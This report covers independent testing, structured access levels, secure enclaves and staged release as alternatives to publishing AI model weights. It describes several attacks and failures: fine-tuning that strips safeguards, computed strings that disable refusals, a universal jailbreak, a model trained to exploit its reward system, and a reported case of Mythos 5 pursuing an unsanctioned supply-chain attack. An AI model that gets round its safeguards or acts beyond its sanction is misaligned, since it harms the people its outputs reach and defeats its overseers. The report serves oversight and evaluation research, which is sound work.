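# Independent testing and shared oversight of high-risk AI models as an alternative to publishing their weights

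## What open weights provide and why an alternative is sought

The weights of an AI model are the numbers it learns in training. They determine how the model turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Some developers publish a model's weights so that anyone can download and run it, which makes the model open-weight. Others keep the weights on their own servers and let people use the model through a website or a programming interface (an API), an arrangement researchers call structured access.

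Publishing a model's weights has large benefits, but nobody can undo it. Since 2019, developers, researchers and governments have proposed, and partly tried, keeping the weights of the riskiest models closed. Independent testers, government bodies and vetted users instead get controlled access and share the work of checking the models. Whether this can replace open weights depends on what people do with published weights.

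### What a holder of the weights can do

To run a model, a person needs its weights, its architecture (the code that specifies its structure) and inference code, which passes inputs through the weights and returns outputs. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) point out in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* that inference code is easy to write, so publishing the architecture and weights effectively releases a working model. It also spares users the expense of training. Seger and colleagues estimated that Meta spent between $1.7 million and $3.4 million on computing to train the largest version of Llama 2, an open-weight model of 2023. Anyone could then rent enough hardware to run it for about $4 an hour.

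Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, expect the risk of misuse at the frontier to come mainly from well-resourced groups, because running and altering the largest open models of 2026 takes substantial hardware and skill. But they add that one skilled team can strip a model's safeguards and republish the result for everyone else. The framework comes from Concordia AI, which works on AI safety, and Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes its own models' weights.

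Anyone who holds the weights can also look inside the model while it runs and can fine-tune it, which means changing the weights by training the model further on a smaller set of chosen examples. Developers use fine-tuning to adapt a general model to a language with few speakers or to a specialised profession. An organisation with sensitive records can inspect and fine-tune the model on its own premises.

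The same powers let people remove safeguards. Developers of closed models usually add filters that screen requests and answers, but a person who runs an open model independently can leave such filters out. For Stable Diffusion, an image generator, Seger and colleagues report that this required deleting one line of code. Refusals that the developer trained into the weights are a little harder to remove, but fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples can undo them, and fine-tuning on harmless data sometimes weakens them by accident. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, count thousands of open text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. In their view, enough fine-tuning can defeat any safeguard, so protective training can at most make removal laborious.

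Open weights can expose weaknesses in closed models. Seger and colleagues describe an attack in which researchers used the weights of two open models to compute strings of characters that switch off a model's refusals. The strings also worked on GPT-4, Bard and Claude, whose weights the researchers did not have.

"Open-weight" is a narrower term than "open source", although many people use the two interchangeably. Most open-weight releases leave out the training data and training code, and some have licences too restrictive to count as open source. For example, Meta barred companies with more than 700 million monthly users from using Llama 2 commercially. Licences do little to prevent misuse, because their terms will not deter someone planning a serious crime.

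### Why publication is final

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of its closed models. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model that people download more than 3 million times a month. OpenAI could stop distributing it, but has no reliable way to stop people from using or sharing existing copies.

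Developers cannot force users of an open-weight model to install a safety update. Many people never install ordinary software updates, even though these usually make the program better for them. A safety update to a model often removes abilities that the earlier version had. Seger and colleagues observe that users who want those abilities have a reason to keep the old version, and that malicious users have the strongest reason.

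Any alternative to open release that involves handing out copies of the weights risks a leak, even if only approved people receive them. Meta at first gave the weights of LLaMA, the predecessor of Llama 2, only to researchers it approved case by case. Within about a week, someone had leaked them to the public.

### Three purposes and their proposed substitutes

Seger and colleagues asked what people want from openness, found three main purposes, and looked for another way to achieve each.

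| Purpose | What open weights supply | Substitutes that Seger and colleagues propose |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluation | Anyone can look for bugs, biases and dangerous behaviour, including behaviour that appears only after fine-tuning | Privileged access for auditors; independently selected red teams (people who attack a model to find its failures); release in stages; bounties for safety flaws |
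| Research and product progress | Anyone can study the model, adapt it and build on it | Plugins; research APIs; gated download (copies for named, vetted recipients only); a body that mediates researchers' access |
| Distributed control | People outside the large companies can shape AI and profit from it | Public deliberation on major decisions; democratic structures inside companies; regulation |

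Evaluation looks the easiest of these to replace, at least for simple faults. Finding an interface glitch or a data leak depends more on having many testers than on having the weights, and a bounty can attract testers. Unexpected abilities are harder to test for. Some emerge only months after release, when somebody finds the right prompt or modifies the model, so an evaluator has to be able to experiment with modified versions. OpenAI's early bounty trial for ChatGPT drew more than 1,500 submissions but, by the company's account, few discoveries that its internal red teams had not already made. This could mean that the internal teams were thorough, but it could equally mean that people who can only type prompts tend to find the same things.

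How much open weights help progress depends on the kind of work. Seger and colleagues thought that openness helped most with new applications, because so many people could tinker, and less with pushing the frontier of capability, which requires money, data and talent that few organisations have. Safety research falls in between. Researchers can often compare models on a benchmark through an API, but interpretability research, which studies the computation inside a model, needs full or nearly full access. In 2023 Seger and colleagues did not think this mattered much for the largest models, since interpretability methods were too immature to run on them. That judgement is now out of date. Casper and colleagues credit the open release of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model, with making independent safety research possible on a model near the frontier.

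The proposed substitutes differ most from open weights in the control they give people outside the company. Seger and colleagues divide this control into influence over how people develop AI, how they use it, who profits and who governs. They argue that open release helps most with development and least with governance, and that it may even strengthen the company that publishes the weights, which can absorb whatever outsiders build on its model. This is a fair warning against equating access to weights with a say in governance. Open weights do, however, let people act without the company, while the proposed substitutes give them a say in its decisions. For example, a business that has a model's weights can keep running the model after its supplier withdraws it, whereas a citizens' assembly would be little help to a business that had lost access.

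Seger herself seems to regard this purpose as central. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarizing reporting by MIT Technology Review, gives her view that the clearest argument for open models is preventing a mass concentration of power. If she is right, the best reason for openness is also the one for which the 2023 analysis found the least direct replacement.

### The case for restriction

Seger and colleagues base their case on two dangers. The first is deliberate misuse, especially for cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. The second is unintentional harm. Many products may be built on one published model, so a flaw in that model spreads to all of them, and nobody is in a position to repair the copies.

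The usual reply is that publishing software code has tended to help defenders. Seger and colleagues answer it with Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe's analysis of when publication favours attack or defence. The outcome depends on whether attackers would have got the knowledge anyway, how well each side can absorb and apply it, how many people will work on defences, whether good fixes exist, and how easily those fixes spread. Software does well on these counts because attackers would probably find the bugs themselves, patches usually fix them completely, and automatic updates deliver the patches. With AI models, attackers can learn much more from publication than they could otherwise, fixes are partial, and nobody can push them to downloaded copies.

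Seger and colleagues call the conclusion tentative, because the balance varies with the model, the use and the components the developer releases. They therefore argue only that some highly capable models will be too risky to publish "at least initially", and that these may become safe to publish later, as defences improve.

### The marginal-risk argument

The main objection to this reasoning is that it uses the wrong baseline for risk. A model may help a criminal without adding anything to what the criminal could get elsewhere. *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023), a Stanford policy brief, therefore examines marginal risk, which is how much an open model increases danger compared with closed models or older tools such as search engines.

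They went through the threats and found little evidence for most of them. Studies had shown that language models could give out dangerous biological information, but the same information was on Wikipedia, and an attacker would still need a laboratory and the skill to use it. Disinformation campaigns have far more trouble spreading their material than writing it. In cybersecurity, defenders would get better tools too. The exception was sexual abuse imagery, where the harm from open models was better documented. But they argued that licensing the largest models would not cover the image generators responsible, which need far less computing power.

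The brief also argues that open models reduce market concentration, allow some research that could not proceed without them, and bring transparency. On an index of how much companies disclose, developers of open models scored on average 20 percentage points higher than closed developers. That figure is weaker support than it looks, since a company could publish a great deal about a model and keep the weights, or release the weights and publish little else.

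The brief came out while the US government was forming its own view on open models. An executive order of October 2023 had directed the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, to prepare a report on them for the president. Casper and colleagues cite the 2024 NTIA report among works that attribute the benefits of open weights to wider research and decentralised power, and among works that discuss monitoring for misuse.

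By then the two camps had moved closer. *Beyond Open vs. Closed* (Bateman, Baer and colleagues, 2024) reports on a meeting that the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, held with experts from companies, universities and civil society, including Seger. The group agreed that release decisions should weigh marginal risks against marginal benefits. They knew of no compelling evidence that a major company had published a model it clearly should not have, but called this judgement tentative because methods for assessing the overall effects were poor. For a small set of more dangerous models, some of them still to come, they endorsed "precautionary friction", meaning steps such as staged release before any publication of weights. They also agreed that publishing weights is not always sufficient for the benefits of openness, and that it is not always necessary either. The search for an alternative depends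 on this last point.

Marginal risk has a weakness as a rule for deciding releases, because the baseline moves. Suppose one model offers slightly more than a search engine, and the next offers slightly more than the first. Each passes when compared with its predecessor, but after ten releases the total increase over the search engine may be very large. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also warns that small increases add up. Tse and colleagues therefore advise developers to review the cumulative trend from time to time, as well as each release.

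### The dispute in 2026

The consensus of 2024 did not hold once open models came close to the best closed ones. In July 2026 the Chinese model Kimi K3 approached the performance of the leading American systems. This set off an industry campaign to defend open weights, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). The campaign made its case in an open letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The signatories concede that developers cannot control weights once they are published and that modified versions are hard to trace, but argue that open models strengthen competition, free customers from dependence on one supplier and let a broad community find and repair weaknesses. They also argue that a few closed models would be single points of failure that can break in ways outsiders cannot detect. Microsoft's *Open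 Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a copy of the letter with its later signatories, lists more than 270 organisations as of 3 August, including Google and OpenAI.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, declined to sign the letter and explained why in the company's *Our position on open-weights models*. He opposes banning open models and regards those without dangerous capabilities as a public good. He wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He mainly disputes the letter's claim that wide access helps defenders more than attackers. He fears the opposite in biology, where a capable model might help somebody weaponise a virus quickly, while a defence would take years to deploy.

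Both sides have money at stake. Anthropic sells access to closed models, and many of the signatories sell chips, hosting or products and benefit when models are free. The two sides disagree about fewer facts than the publicity suggested, and testing could resolve much of that disagreement.

Keeping one company's weights closed also protects the public only until another developer releases a comparable open model. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, cites an estimate by the UK government's AI Security Institute that the leading open models trail the best closed ones by four to seven months in cyber capabilities. Most of the capable open models are Chinese, and it is unclear whether China will keep publishing them. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that Xi Jinping encouraged open source in a July 2026 speech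 that also called for AI to remain secure and controllable.

A developer can also let outsiders test a model before publishing its weights. Z.AI let vetted security partners examine its model GLM-5.3 before it opened wider access, and published the full weights only after its safety evaluations. This testing did not settle whether Z.AI should have published the weights, since Anthropic argued, in a report that *Media Monitor* describes, that the model's free availability poses a major risk of cyberattacks.

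A substitute for open weights has to serve the same three purposes as the weights did. Outside evaluators should be able to find what a person with a copy could find, and to publish it even when the developer would rather they did not. Researchers should be able to run experiments that require access to the model's internals. Control is the most demanding purpose, because somebody other than the developer must be able to change what happens to the model, even when the developer objects. Much of the argument for closed weights concerns risk. If risk were the only concern, the safest model would be one that nobody outside the company could access, but such a model would serve none of these purposes.

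## How outsiders can examine a model without a copy of its weights

The term structured access dates from 2022, when Toby Shevlane, a researcher in AI governance, described what some developers were already doing and suggested how they could go further. Shevlane's *Sharing Powerful AI Models* uses GPT-3 as its main example, an OpenAI language model that researchers and companies used through an API. OpenAI could set rules, such as a ban on targeted political advertising, watch for violations and cut off anyone who broke them. It could also restrict or withdraw access if the model proved harmful.

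Outsiders can do a good deal of research through an interface that only returns text. They used one to measure how truthful GPT-3's answers were and to look for biases. But Shevlane thought developers should expose as much of a model's internal workings as they could without letting an attacker steal the model. In one proposal, researchers would submit code, and the developer would run it on the model and return only the results.

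*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides a tester's access into three parts: what the tester can do with the model, what the developer discloses about it, and how long the tester has. Its main aim is to reduce false negatives, which are test results that miss a dangerous capability the model has.

### What each depth of access allows

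With black-box access, a tester sends inputs and reads outputs, but the developer can still provide much more access than the public gets. It can supply a "helpful-only" version of the model, which has not been trained to refuse harmful requests. It can also switch off the filters and show the model's chain of thought, the reasoning the model writes out before answering. These measures help a tester distinguish a model that cannot do a task from one that refuses to. In a 2026 exercise, for example, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran seven models on practice computer networks with the developers' cyber filters switched off to measure the models' underlying ability.

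A black-box test shows how a model responds to particular inputs. If the model produces working attack code, it has that capability, but a failure tells the tester only about the inputs tried. Black-box access carries less security risk than deeper access. Testers still learn which prompts defeat the safeguards, and a dishonest tester could use the model's answers to train an imitation, a technique called distillation.

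Grey-box access adds some of the internals, such as the probability that the model assigns to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Suppose a model gives the correct answer to a dangerous question 1% of the time. A tester who samples 100 answers has a 37% chance (0.99 to the power of 100) of never seeing it. If the answer is a single token, a tester who can read the probabilities sees the 1% immediately.

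Charnock and colleagues also count fine-tuning on the tester's own data as grey-box access. Testers can use it to check whether modest further training would bring out a capability that prompts do not. Leaks from grey-box access are also more serious. Researchers have used token probabilities to work out details of a closed model's architecture, and a fine-tuning recipe that removes safeguards would be valuable to a criminal.

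White-box access lets a tester examine everything inside the model. The tester can read and change its activations, the values it computes while processing an input, and can train a probe on them. A probe is a small program that detects whether the model internally represents something, such as that its own statement is false. The tester also gets gradients, which show how a small change in each internal value would alter the output, and a computer can use them to search methodically for inputs that make the model fail. These methods can show what a model has learned and sometimes why it behaves as it does. But somebody who collects enough activations and gradients may be able to reconstruct parts of the model.

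Forbidding the weights to leave the building is a poor security rule by itself. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) note that sharing a small subset of the weights would probably be harmless, while sharing certain products of weights and activations could let the recipient calculate the weights. They suggest letting a developer object to a specific request and having somebody rule on the objection.

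### What the developer discloses

Testers also need information that they could not easily get even with full access to the model. Charnock and colleagues list four kinds. Details of the training data suggest which dangerous subjects the model may have learned. Deployment settings, such as the developer's standing instructions and the tools the model is given, show what it will be able to do in use. The developer's own test results reveal gaps in testing that an outsider could fill, and a description of the safeguards shows the tester what to attack.

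Developers can disclose very little to outside testers. METR, a US nonprofit that tests frontier models, once received an attestation from OpenAI that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. With the full reports and transcripts, a tester could check whether a low score reflected a real limit of the model or a weak test. The transcripts may contain hazardous biological information or working attacks on the safeguards, which is a reasonable ground for redaction, but developers could also use it as a pretext.

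Charnock and colleagues combine the three parts into access levels. Each level includes everything in the one before.

| | AL1 | AL2 adds | AL3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Outputs, chain of thought, versions saved during training, helpful-only version, filters on or off | Fine-tuning on the tester's data, control over sampling, token probabilities, the filters' responses | All activations and gradients, fine-tuning towards an objective the tester defines, direct access to the filters |
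| Information | Standing instructions, tools, sensitive topics in the training data, brief statements about internal tests, description of safeguards | Detailed settings, full description of internal test methods | Breakdown of the training data, complete internal reports and transcripts, filter thresholds |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
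| Suggested use | Minor updates and low-risk models | Significant jumps in capability | Step changes, or cases where the release decision depends on the result |

The levels interpret the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which calls on developers to give outside testers "appropriate" access but doesn't define the term. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the Code as a voluntary tool for complying with the EU's AI Act. Charnock and colleagues match AL1 to what the Code calls best practice, AL2 to the state of the art and AL3 to more innovative methods. They think AL2 is clearly feasible for frontier companies. As of January 2026, they knew of no outside tester that had tried white-box access on a closed model.

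In theory, AL3 would let a tester run almost any experiment that a person with a copy of the weights could run. Only a few people would have this access, for a limited time and with the developer's permission.

Researchers do not yet use the access labels consistently. Charnock and colleagues put the raw chain of thought in AL1, but RUSI, a British defence think tank, adopted their three levels in a 2026 report and put the raw chain of thought in AL2. Casper and colleagues treat fine-tuning as a white-box technique, while Charnock and colleagues call it grey-box. Testers should list their methods in their reports, because "grey-box" alone could mean several things.

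### Evidence that depth matters

In 2024, as far as the public knew, outside audits of leading closed models relied on black-box access and limited documentation. Casper and colleagues argued that year that a finite number of queries can reveal faults but can never guarantee that there are none. A developer that knows the test can also train the model to pass it without fixing the underlying flaw.

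Testing for sycophancy, a model's tendency to pander to its user, shows what white-box access adds to black-box access. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a chatbot answers differently when users say they are conservative or liberal. With black-box access, the auditor can compare many pairs of answers and find no difference. White-box access also lets the auditor train a classifier on the model's activations to guess the user's politics. If the classifier fails, the model probably does not retain that information and so cannot tailor its answers to it. This is much stronger evidence than matching answers, although interpretability methods are imperfect and a different classifier might succeed.

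The paper is an argument backed by a survey of other research. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) adds experimental evidence. The researchers applied eight "unlearning" methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model. These methods are meant to erase a chosen subject from a model while leaving the rest of its knowledge intact. The subject in this experiment was biology that could help someone make a weapon. The researchers ended up with 65 models at various stages of unlearning.

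They then tried to recover the knowledge with five attacks that used only prompts and six that altered the model by disturbing its activations, deleting some of its weights or fine-tuning it. They measured the results with a multiple-choice biology test, on which random guessing scores about 25%. The table shows results for the original model and three of the unlearning methods.

| Model | Score before attack | After the best prompt attack | After the best attack that altered the model |
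|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| Erasure of Language Memory | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| Tamper Attack Resistance | 28% | 29% | 36% |

Representation rerouting had the best unlearning score of the eight methods, at 0.96. The score is the fall in biology accuracy minus any loss of general ability, divided by the fall that would bring the model down to guessing, so a perfect result is 1. A tester with only prompts would have seen a model that was almost guessing, and could easily have reported that the knowledge was gone. Fine-tuning brought nearly all of it back. Tamper Attack Resistance resisted fine-tuning better, but it had damaged the model so badly that the model struggled to write fluently.

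Across the 65 models, the better of two kinds of fine-tuning matched or beat the best prompt attack on 64. Che and colleagues also tested the models against a private prompt attack from AISI that most of them had not seen, and fine-tuning did at least as well on 60. Fine-tuning took at most 16 training steps and 128 examples. For six of the eight methods, a single step raised the score by more than 25 percentage points.

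The fine-tuning most likely uncovered existing knowledge of biology rather than teaching it. Some of the training examples were biology papers, but a single step on 64 examples seems far too little to teach so much. The experiment was also limited to one small model, in which Che and colleagues had deliberately hidden the knowledge. A frontier model that has never learned a subject would not behave like this, and nobody knows how often frontier models have hidden abilities that prompts miss but fine-tuning reveals.

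In an Anthropic experiment described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to pursue a concealed goal, which was to do whatever it believed the automatic scoring system used in its training would reward, including exploiting that system's errors. Four teams who did not know the goal investigated the model. The three teams with the weights and the training data found the goal. The fourth, which had only an API and no training data, did not. This result agrees with Che and colleagues', but it is weaker evidence that deeper access to the model helps, because only one team had restricted access and it lacked the training data as well as the weights. The successful teams' methods included searching the training data, so having that data may have mattered as much as access to the model.

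There is also a reasonable case for black-box tests. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that they should be the minimum for any audit, partly because their results reflect how the system behaves in practice. Fine-tuning changes a model, so if only the company can fine-tune it, an alarming score after fine-tuning may reflect a danger that no user will ever face.

The right test depends on the decision it will inform. A company about to open a chatbot to the public needs to know how the complete system behaves, including its filters. If it is considering publishing the weights or letting customers fine-tune the model, it needs to know what the altered model can do. Tests of altered models are also useful for closed models, because weights can be stolen and users keep inventing new prompts. Che and colleagues found that adding results from altered models modestly improved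 predictions of the worst behavior that prompts could elicit, raising the correlation between predicted and actual results from 0.77 to 0.83.

Testers also have better tools for this than they did in 2024. *TamperBench* (2026) is a toolkit of attacks that alter a model and defences against them. After each attack, it measures general ability as well as harmful behaviour, so testers can tell a dangerous model from one that the attack has broken.

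### How long testers get

Under the Code of Practice, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most model evaluations. Apollo Research, which tests for scheming and deception, and AISI each had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025. Even AL1, the most basic level, requires four times as long.

In a few days, testers can run existing benchmarks and try known prompt attacks. Charnock and colleagues think that even three weeks is usually too short to design new tests, build the software that lets a model act as an agent, or repeat failed runs. Deeper access can save some time. For instance, testers who can see token probabilities need fewer samples to make a precise estimate. But testers also need time to use the information they receive, and in five days they will not get far into a thousand pages of internal reports.

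Longer tests can delay a release. The developer may also keep changing the model during testing, so testers finish a careful study of a version that nobody will use. A short check of the final version would help with this, provided the developer disclosed what had changed.

There is little public information on testing times in 2026, and it is mixed. According to CEPA, a think tank, AISI published an evaluation of Claude Mythos within a week of Anthropic's decision that the model was too dangerous to release. That shows how quickly a well-equipped institute can publish, but not how long it had the model. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* relays a Financial Times report that Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to AISI before release, although similar US organisations had access. The model launched on 1 September, for approved partners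 only.

### One suspected capability at three levels

Suppose a developer says its new model cannot help a beginner fix mistakes in growing a dangerous virus, because training removed that knowledge. An outside tester has a private set of multiple-choice questions about such mistakes. Guessing would score 25%, and practising virologists score 60% (both numbers are invented).

At AL1, the tester puts the questions to the helpful-only version with the filters off. The model scores 27%, and its chain of thought appears to show honest attempts. The tester also picks one harder task and tries the same prompt 300 times without success, so the tester can say with 95% confidence that the model succeeds at that task with that prompt less than about 1% of the time. The tester can report that the capability did not appear under the methods used, but cannot conclude that the model lacks it, as the rerouted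 models in Che and colleagues' experiment show. Had the model scored 65%, the tester could have rejected the developer's statement without deeper access.

At AL2, the tester fine-tunes the model on a hundred ordinary biology papers, and its score rises to 58%. To check whether the papers themselves supplied the knowledge, the tester gives the same training to an older model that lacked knowledge of the subject. Its score stays at 26%. The tester can conclude that the first model's knowledge survived and that anyone able to fine-tune the model could probably recover it cheaply. This is a strong reason against publishing the weights. It does not show that a customer using the filtered chatbot could get the same help. Testing that would require a separate test of the chatbot.

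If fine-tuning had also failed and the score had stayed at 27%, the tester could look for the knowledge directly at AL3. Probes might show that the model distinguishes right answers from wrong ones while choosing wrong ones, which would suggest that it was concealing a capability. If the probes found nothing, and the training records showed that the developer had excluded the relevant papers from the start, the tester could report that several methods had failed to find the capability and that there was a good explanation for its absence. This would still fall short of proof, but it would be a reasonable basis for a decision to release the model, which the first 27% score was not.

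### Keeping deep access secure

Developers often give security as the reason for refusing access at this depth. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a RUSI report, examines how good that reason is. It draws on workshops and consultations with 39 experts and presents a matrix that rates how much each kind of access adds to each kind of risk. Google supported the project.

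Hurel and colleagues rate permission to change a model's internals as the most dangerous, because the holder could remove safeguards or insert a backdoor, a hidden trigger for harmful behaviour. Permission to read the internals creates a high risk of theft. Ordinary querying is safer overall, but they still rate it as a medium risk for theft, through distillation, and a high risk for discovering ways around safeguards. The ratings are expert judgements that the report calls indicative, so they are more useful for choosing precautions than for deciding whether a given test is safe enough.

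Many of the precautions are ordinary computer security. Testers get only the functions their agreed test requires, a rule known as least privilege. They log in with hardware keys, and their credentials expire automatically when the test ends. The developer logs their sessions, and contracts require testers to destroy sensitive data afterwards. Hurel and colleagues stress expiry and credentials because a stolen or forgotten account is dangerous at every level of access.

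Casper and colleagues describe two main arrangements for white-box testing. In one, testers work on the developer's premises, on machines from which they cannot remove the model. Nuclear inspection is a precedent, as the International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 inspectors who visit facilities in person. On-site work is flexible, because testers can decide what to try next after seeing each result, but it is expensive.

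In the other arrangement, the tester sends code to the developer's servers through a remote interface. Casper and colleagues call this de facto white-box access when the tester can run any analysis but cannot copy the weights. Testers could first develop their code on a mock model with the same structure. Nobody has yet designed an interface that is flexible enough for thorough testing and also reliably prevents testers from reconstructing the model.

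Under both arrangements, a developer that logs every session can read the test questions and could train its next model on them. An enclave is a part of a computer that the hardware seals off so that even the machine's owner cannot see inside. It can protect both the questions and the model. Before anyone sends it data, the hardware produces a signed record of the software it is running, and each party can check that this is the software they agreed on. The parties then send the model and the questions to the enclave in encrypted form, and the enclave runs the test and releases only the agreed results.

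*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes a 2024 trial of this approach by OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds privacy software, with AISI and Anthropic. Instead of a secret model and secret test data, they used GPT-2, an old public model, and five rows of a public biology dataset. Preparing, approving and running the test took 28 minutes with everyone on a call. Moving the data, running the test and returning the results took 71 seconds of that, and people spent the rest agreeing on what to run.

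Two years later, the method worked in a test where both sides had real secrets to protect. Google DeepMind (2026) announced in August that outside organisations had tested one of its Gemini models against confidential questions. The testers were AVERI, a US auditing institute, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. They could not see the weights of the model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and Google DeepMind could not see their prompts or the answers.

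This was a real advance, but only a limited step toward deep access. The testers sent prompts and received answers, which is black-box testing with better secrecy. The model was also small and no longer recent. Hurel and colleagues had already listed Gemini 3.1 Pro among the frontier models three months earlier.

Larger models raise problems that the 2024 trial did not face. A frontier model runs on many chips at once, so a test needs a cluster of enclaves, and the timing of messages between them could reveal how the model works. Trask and colleagues had no way to hide the model's architecture from the person writing the test, which did not matter for GPT-2 but would for a commercial model. Approval is also slow for exploratory work, where each experiment depends on the last. At 28 minutes each, 17 experiments would fill an eight-hour day. More broadly, the UK government's *Secure AI infrastructure*,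 a call for information, asks how to protect weights strongly without making AI systems slower or less available.

Enclaves and expiring passwords stop people from taking the model but do much less to stop it from doing damage during a test. The settings that make a test of hacking ability realistic also make it more dangerous. In the exercise with seven models, AISI switched the filters off and left internet access on, because a human attacker would have it. On 1 October 2026, AISI announced that it had tightened the security of its frontier evaluations and that more work remained. Later that month, it published an analysis of why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued an unsanctioned supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people will install).

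## Staged release and vetted early users

Even after thorough testing, the developer must decide who may use the model. In a staged release, it widens access in steps, leaving time between them to observe and fix problems. The developer usually vets the first users by checking who they are and why they need the model. The term for these users in US policy is "trusted partners".

### The procedure

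| Step | What happens | Who decides | On what evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set a threshold | The developer names a level of risk above which it will not release a model to everyone at once | The developer, in its own safety policy | Its own tests of the model, sometimes with outsiders' tests |
| Admit a first group | Vetted users get the model | The developer, sometimes after consulting a government | Applicants' identity, security and need |
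| Watch use | The developer logs and reviews what the first group does | The developer | Logs, users' reports, attempts to break the safeguards |
| Fix | The developer improves the safeguards, and early users repair weaknesses in their own systems | Each for its own systems | The faults found so far |
| Widen, hold or withdraw | More people get access, or nobody new does, or the developer takes the model back | The developer, unless a government overrules it | Whether the safeguards withstand attack |

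OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra went through most of these steps in about a month. It was the first OpenAI model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in the company's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a model at this level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. In early August, Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would slow the model's development until it had the right safeguards. OpenAI made this decision itself, and a White House official said that the company had informed the administration voluntarily.

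On 3 September OpenAI began releasing Astra, starting with organisations in Daybreak Access, its programme for vetted users. The first stage was meant to let businesses address security vulnerabilities, according to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026). Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that paying customers were to follow within days, but that the strongest cyber functions stayed with a small group of trusted testers. Because little software can be repaired in a few days, most of the protection had to come from the safeguards and from giving different users different abilities, rather than from the delay.

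Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), a newsletter article, objects that the company makes the final decision. Before OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public in April 2026, AISI found a universal jailbreak, a method of getting past a model's safeguards on almost any request, in six hours. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and its outside testers had confirmed this. But AISI could not properly test the final version, and OpenAI had no obligation to wait until it could. Governments do sometimes intervene. In June 2026, a US export-control order suspended access to two Anthropic models.

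### GPT-2

The practice goes back to GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI published a small version with 124 million weights but held back the largest, which had 1.5 billion, because it feared people would use the full model to mass-produce fake news, spam and impersonations. OpenAI then released two intermediate sizes in May and August, gave several research groups early access to study the risks, and published the full model in November.

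By then OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Its research partners had found that people often judged the model's text credible. OpenAI had also built a detector that recognised about 95% of the full model's output, but it considered the detector too inaccurate to use alone.

Many researchers thought OpenAI had exaggerated the danger, and some called the announcement a publicity stunt. Academics also complained that they could not check claims about a model they did not have. In August 2019 two graduate students at Brown University published their own version of the full-size model, trained with roughly $50,000 of computing. The lack of observed misuse is weak evidence for either side, because for most of those nine months the public had only the smaller versions.

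GPT-2's staged release ended with the publication of its weights. The restricted models of 2026 have so far moved towards general access through their developers' servers, so the developers can still change or withdraw them at the last stage.

### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview and gave it to a group of cybersecurity defenders, under the name Project Glasswing, instead of releasing it to the public. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, wrote the same day that, according to Anthropic, the model was so good at cybersecurity research that the software industry needed time to prepare.

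Most of the launch partners listed in Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* were large technology companies: Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Apple, the chip designers Nvidia and Broadcom, and the network equipment maker Cisco. The others were two security firms, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits for the model and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

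By 22 May, the roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February.

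Anthropic also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone may read and use. Volunteers maintain many of these projects. Far fewer serious flaws were repaired than found.

| Stage, as of 22 May 2026 | High- or critical-severity flaws |
|---|---|
| Estimated by the model | 6,202 |
| Checked by people, mostly at outside security firms | 1,752 |
| Real flaws among those checked | 1,587 |
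| Confirmed as high or critical severity | 1,094 |
| Reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

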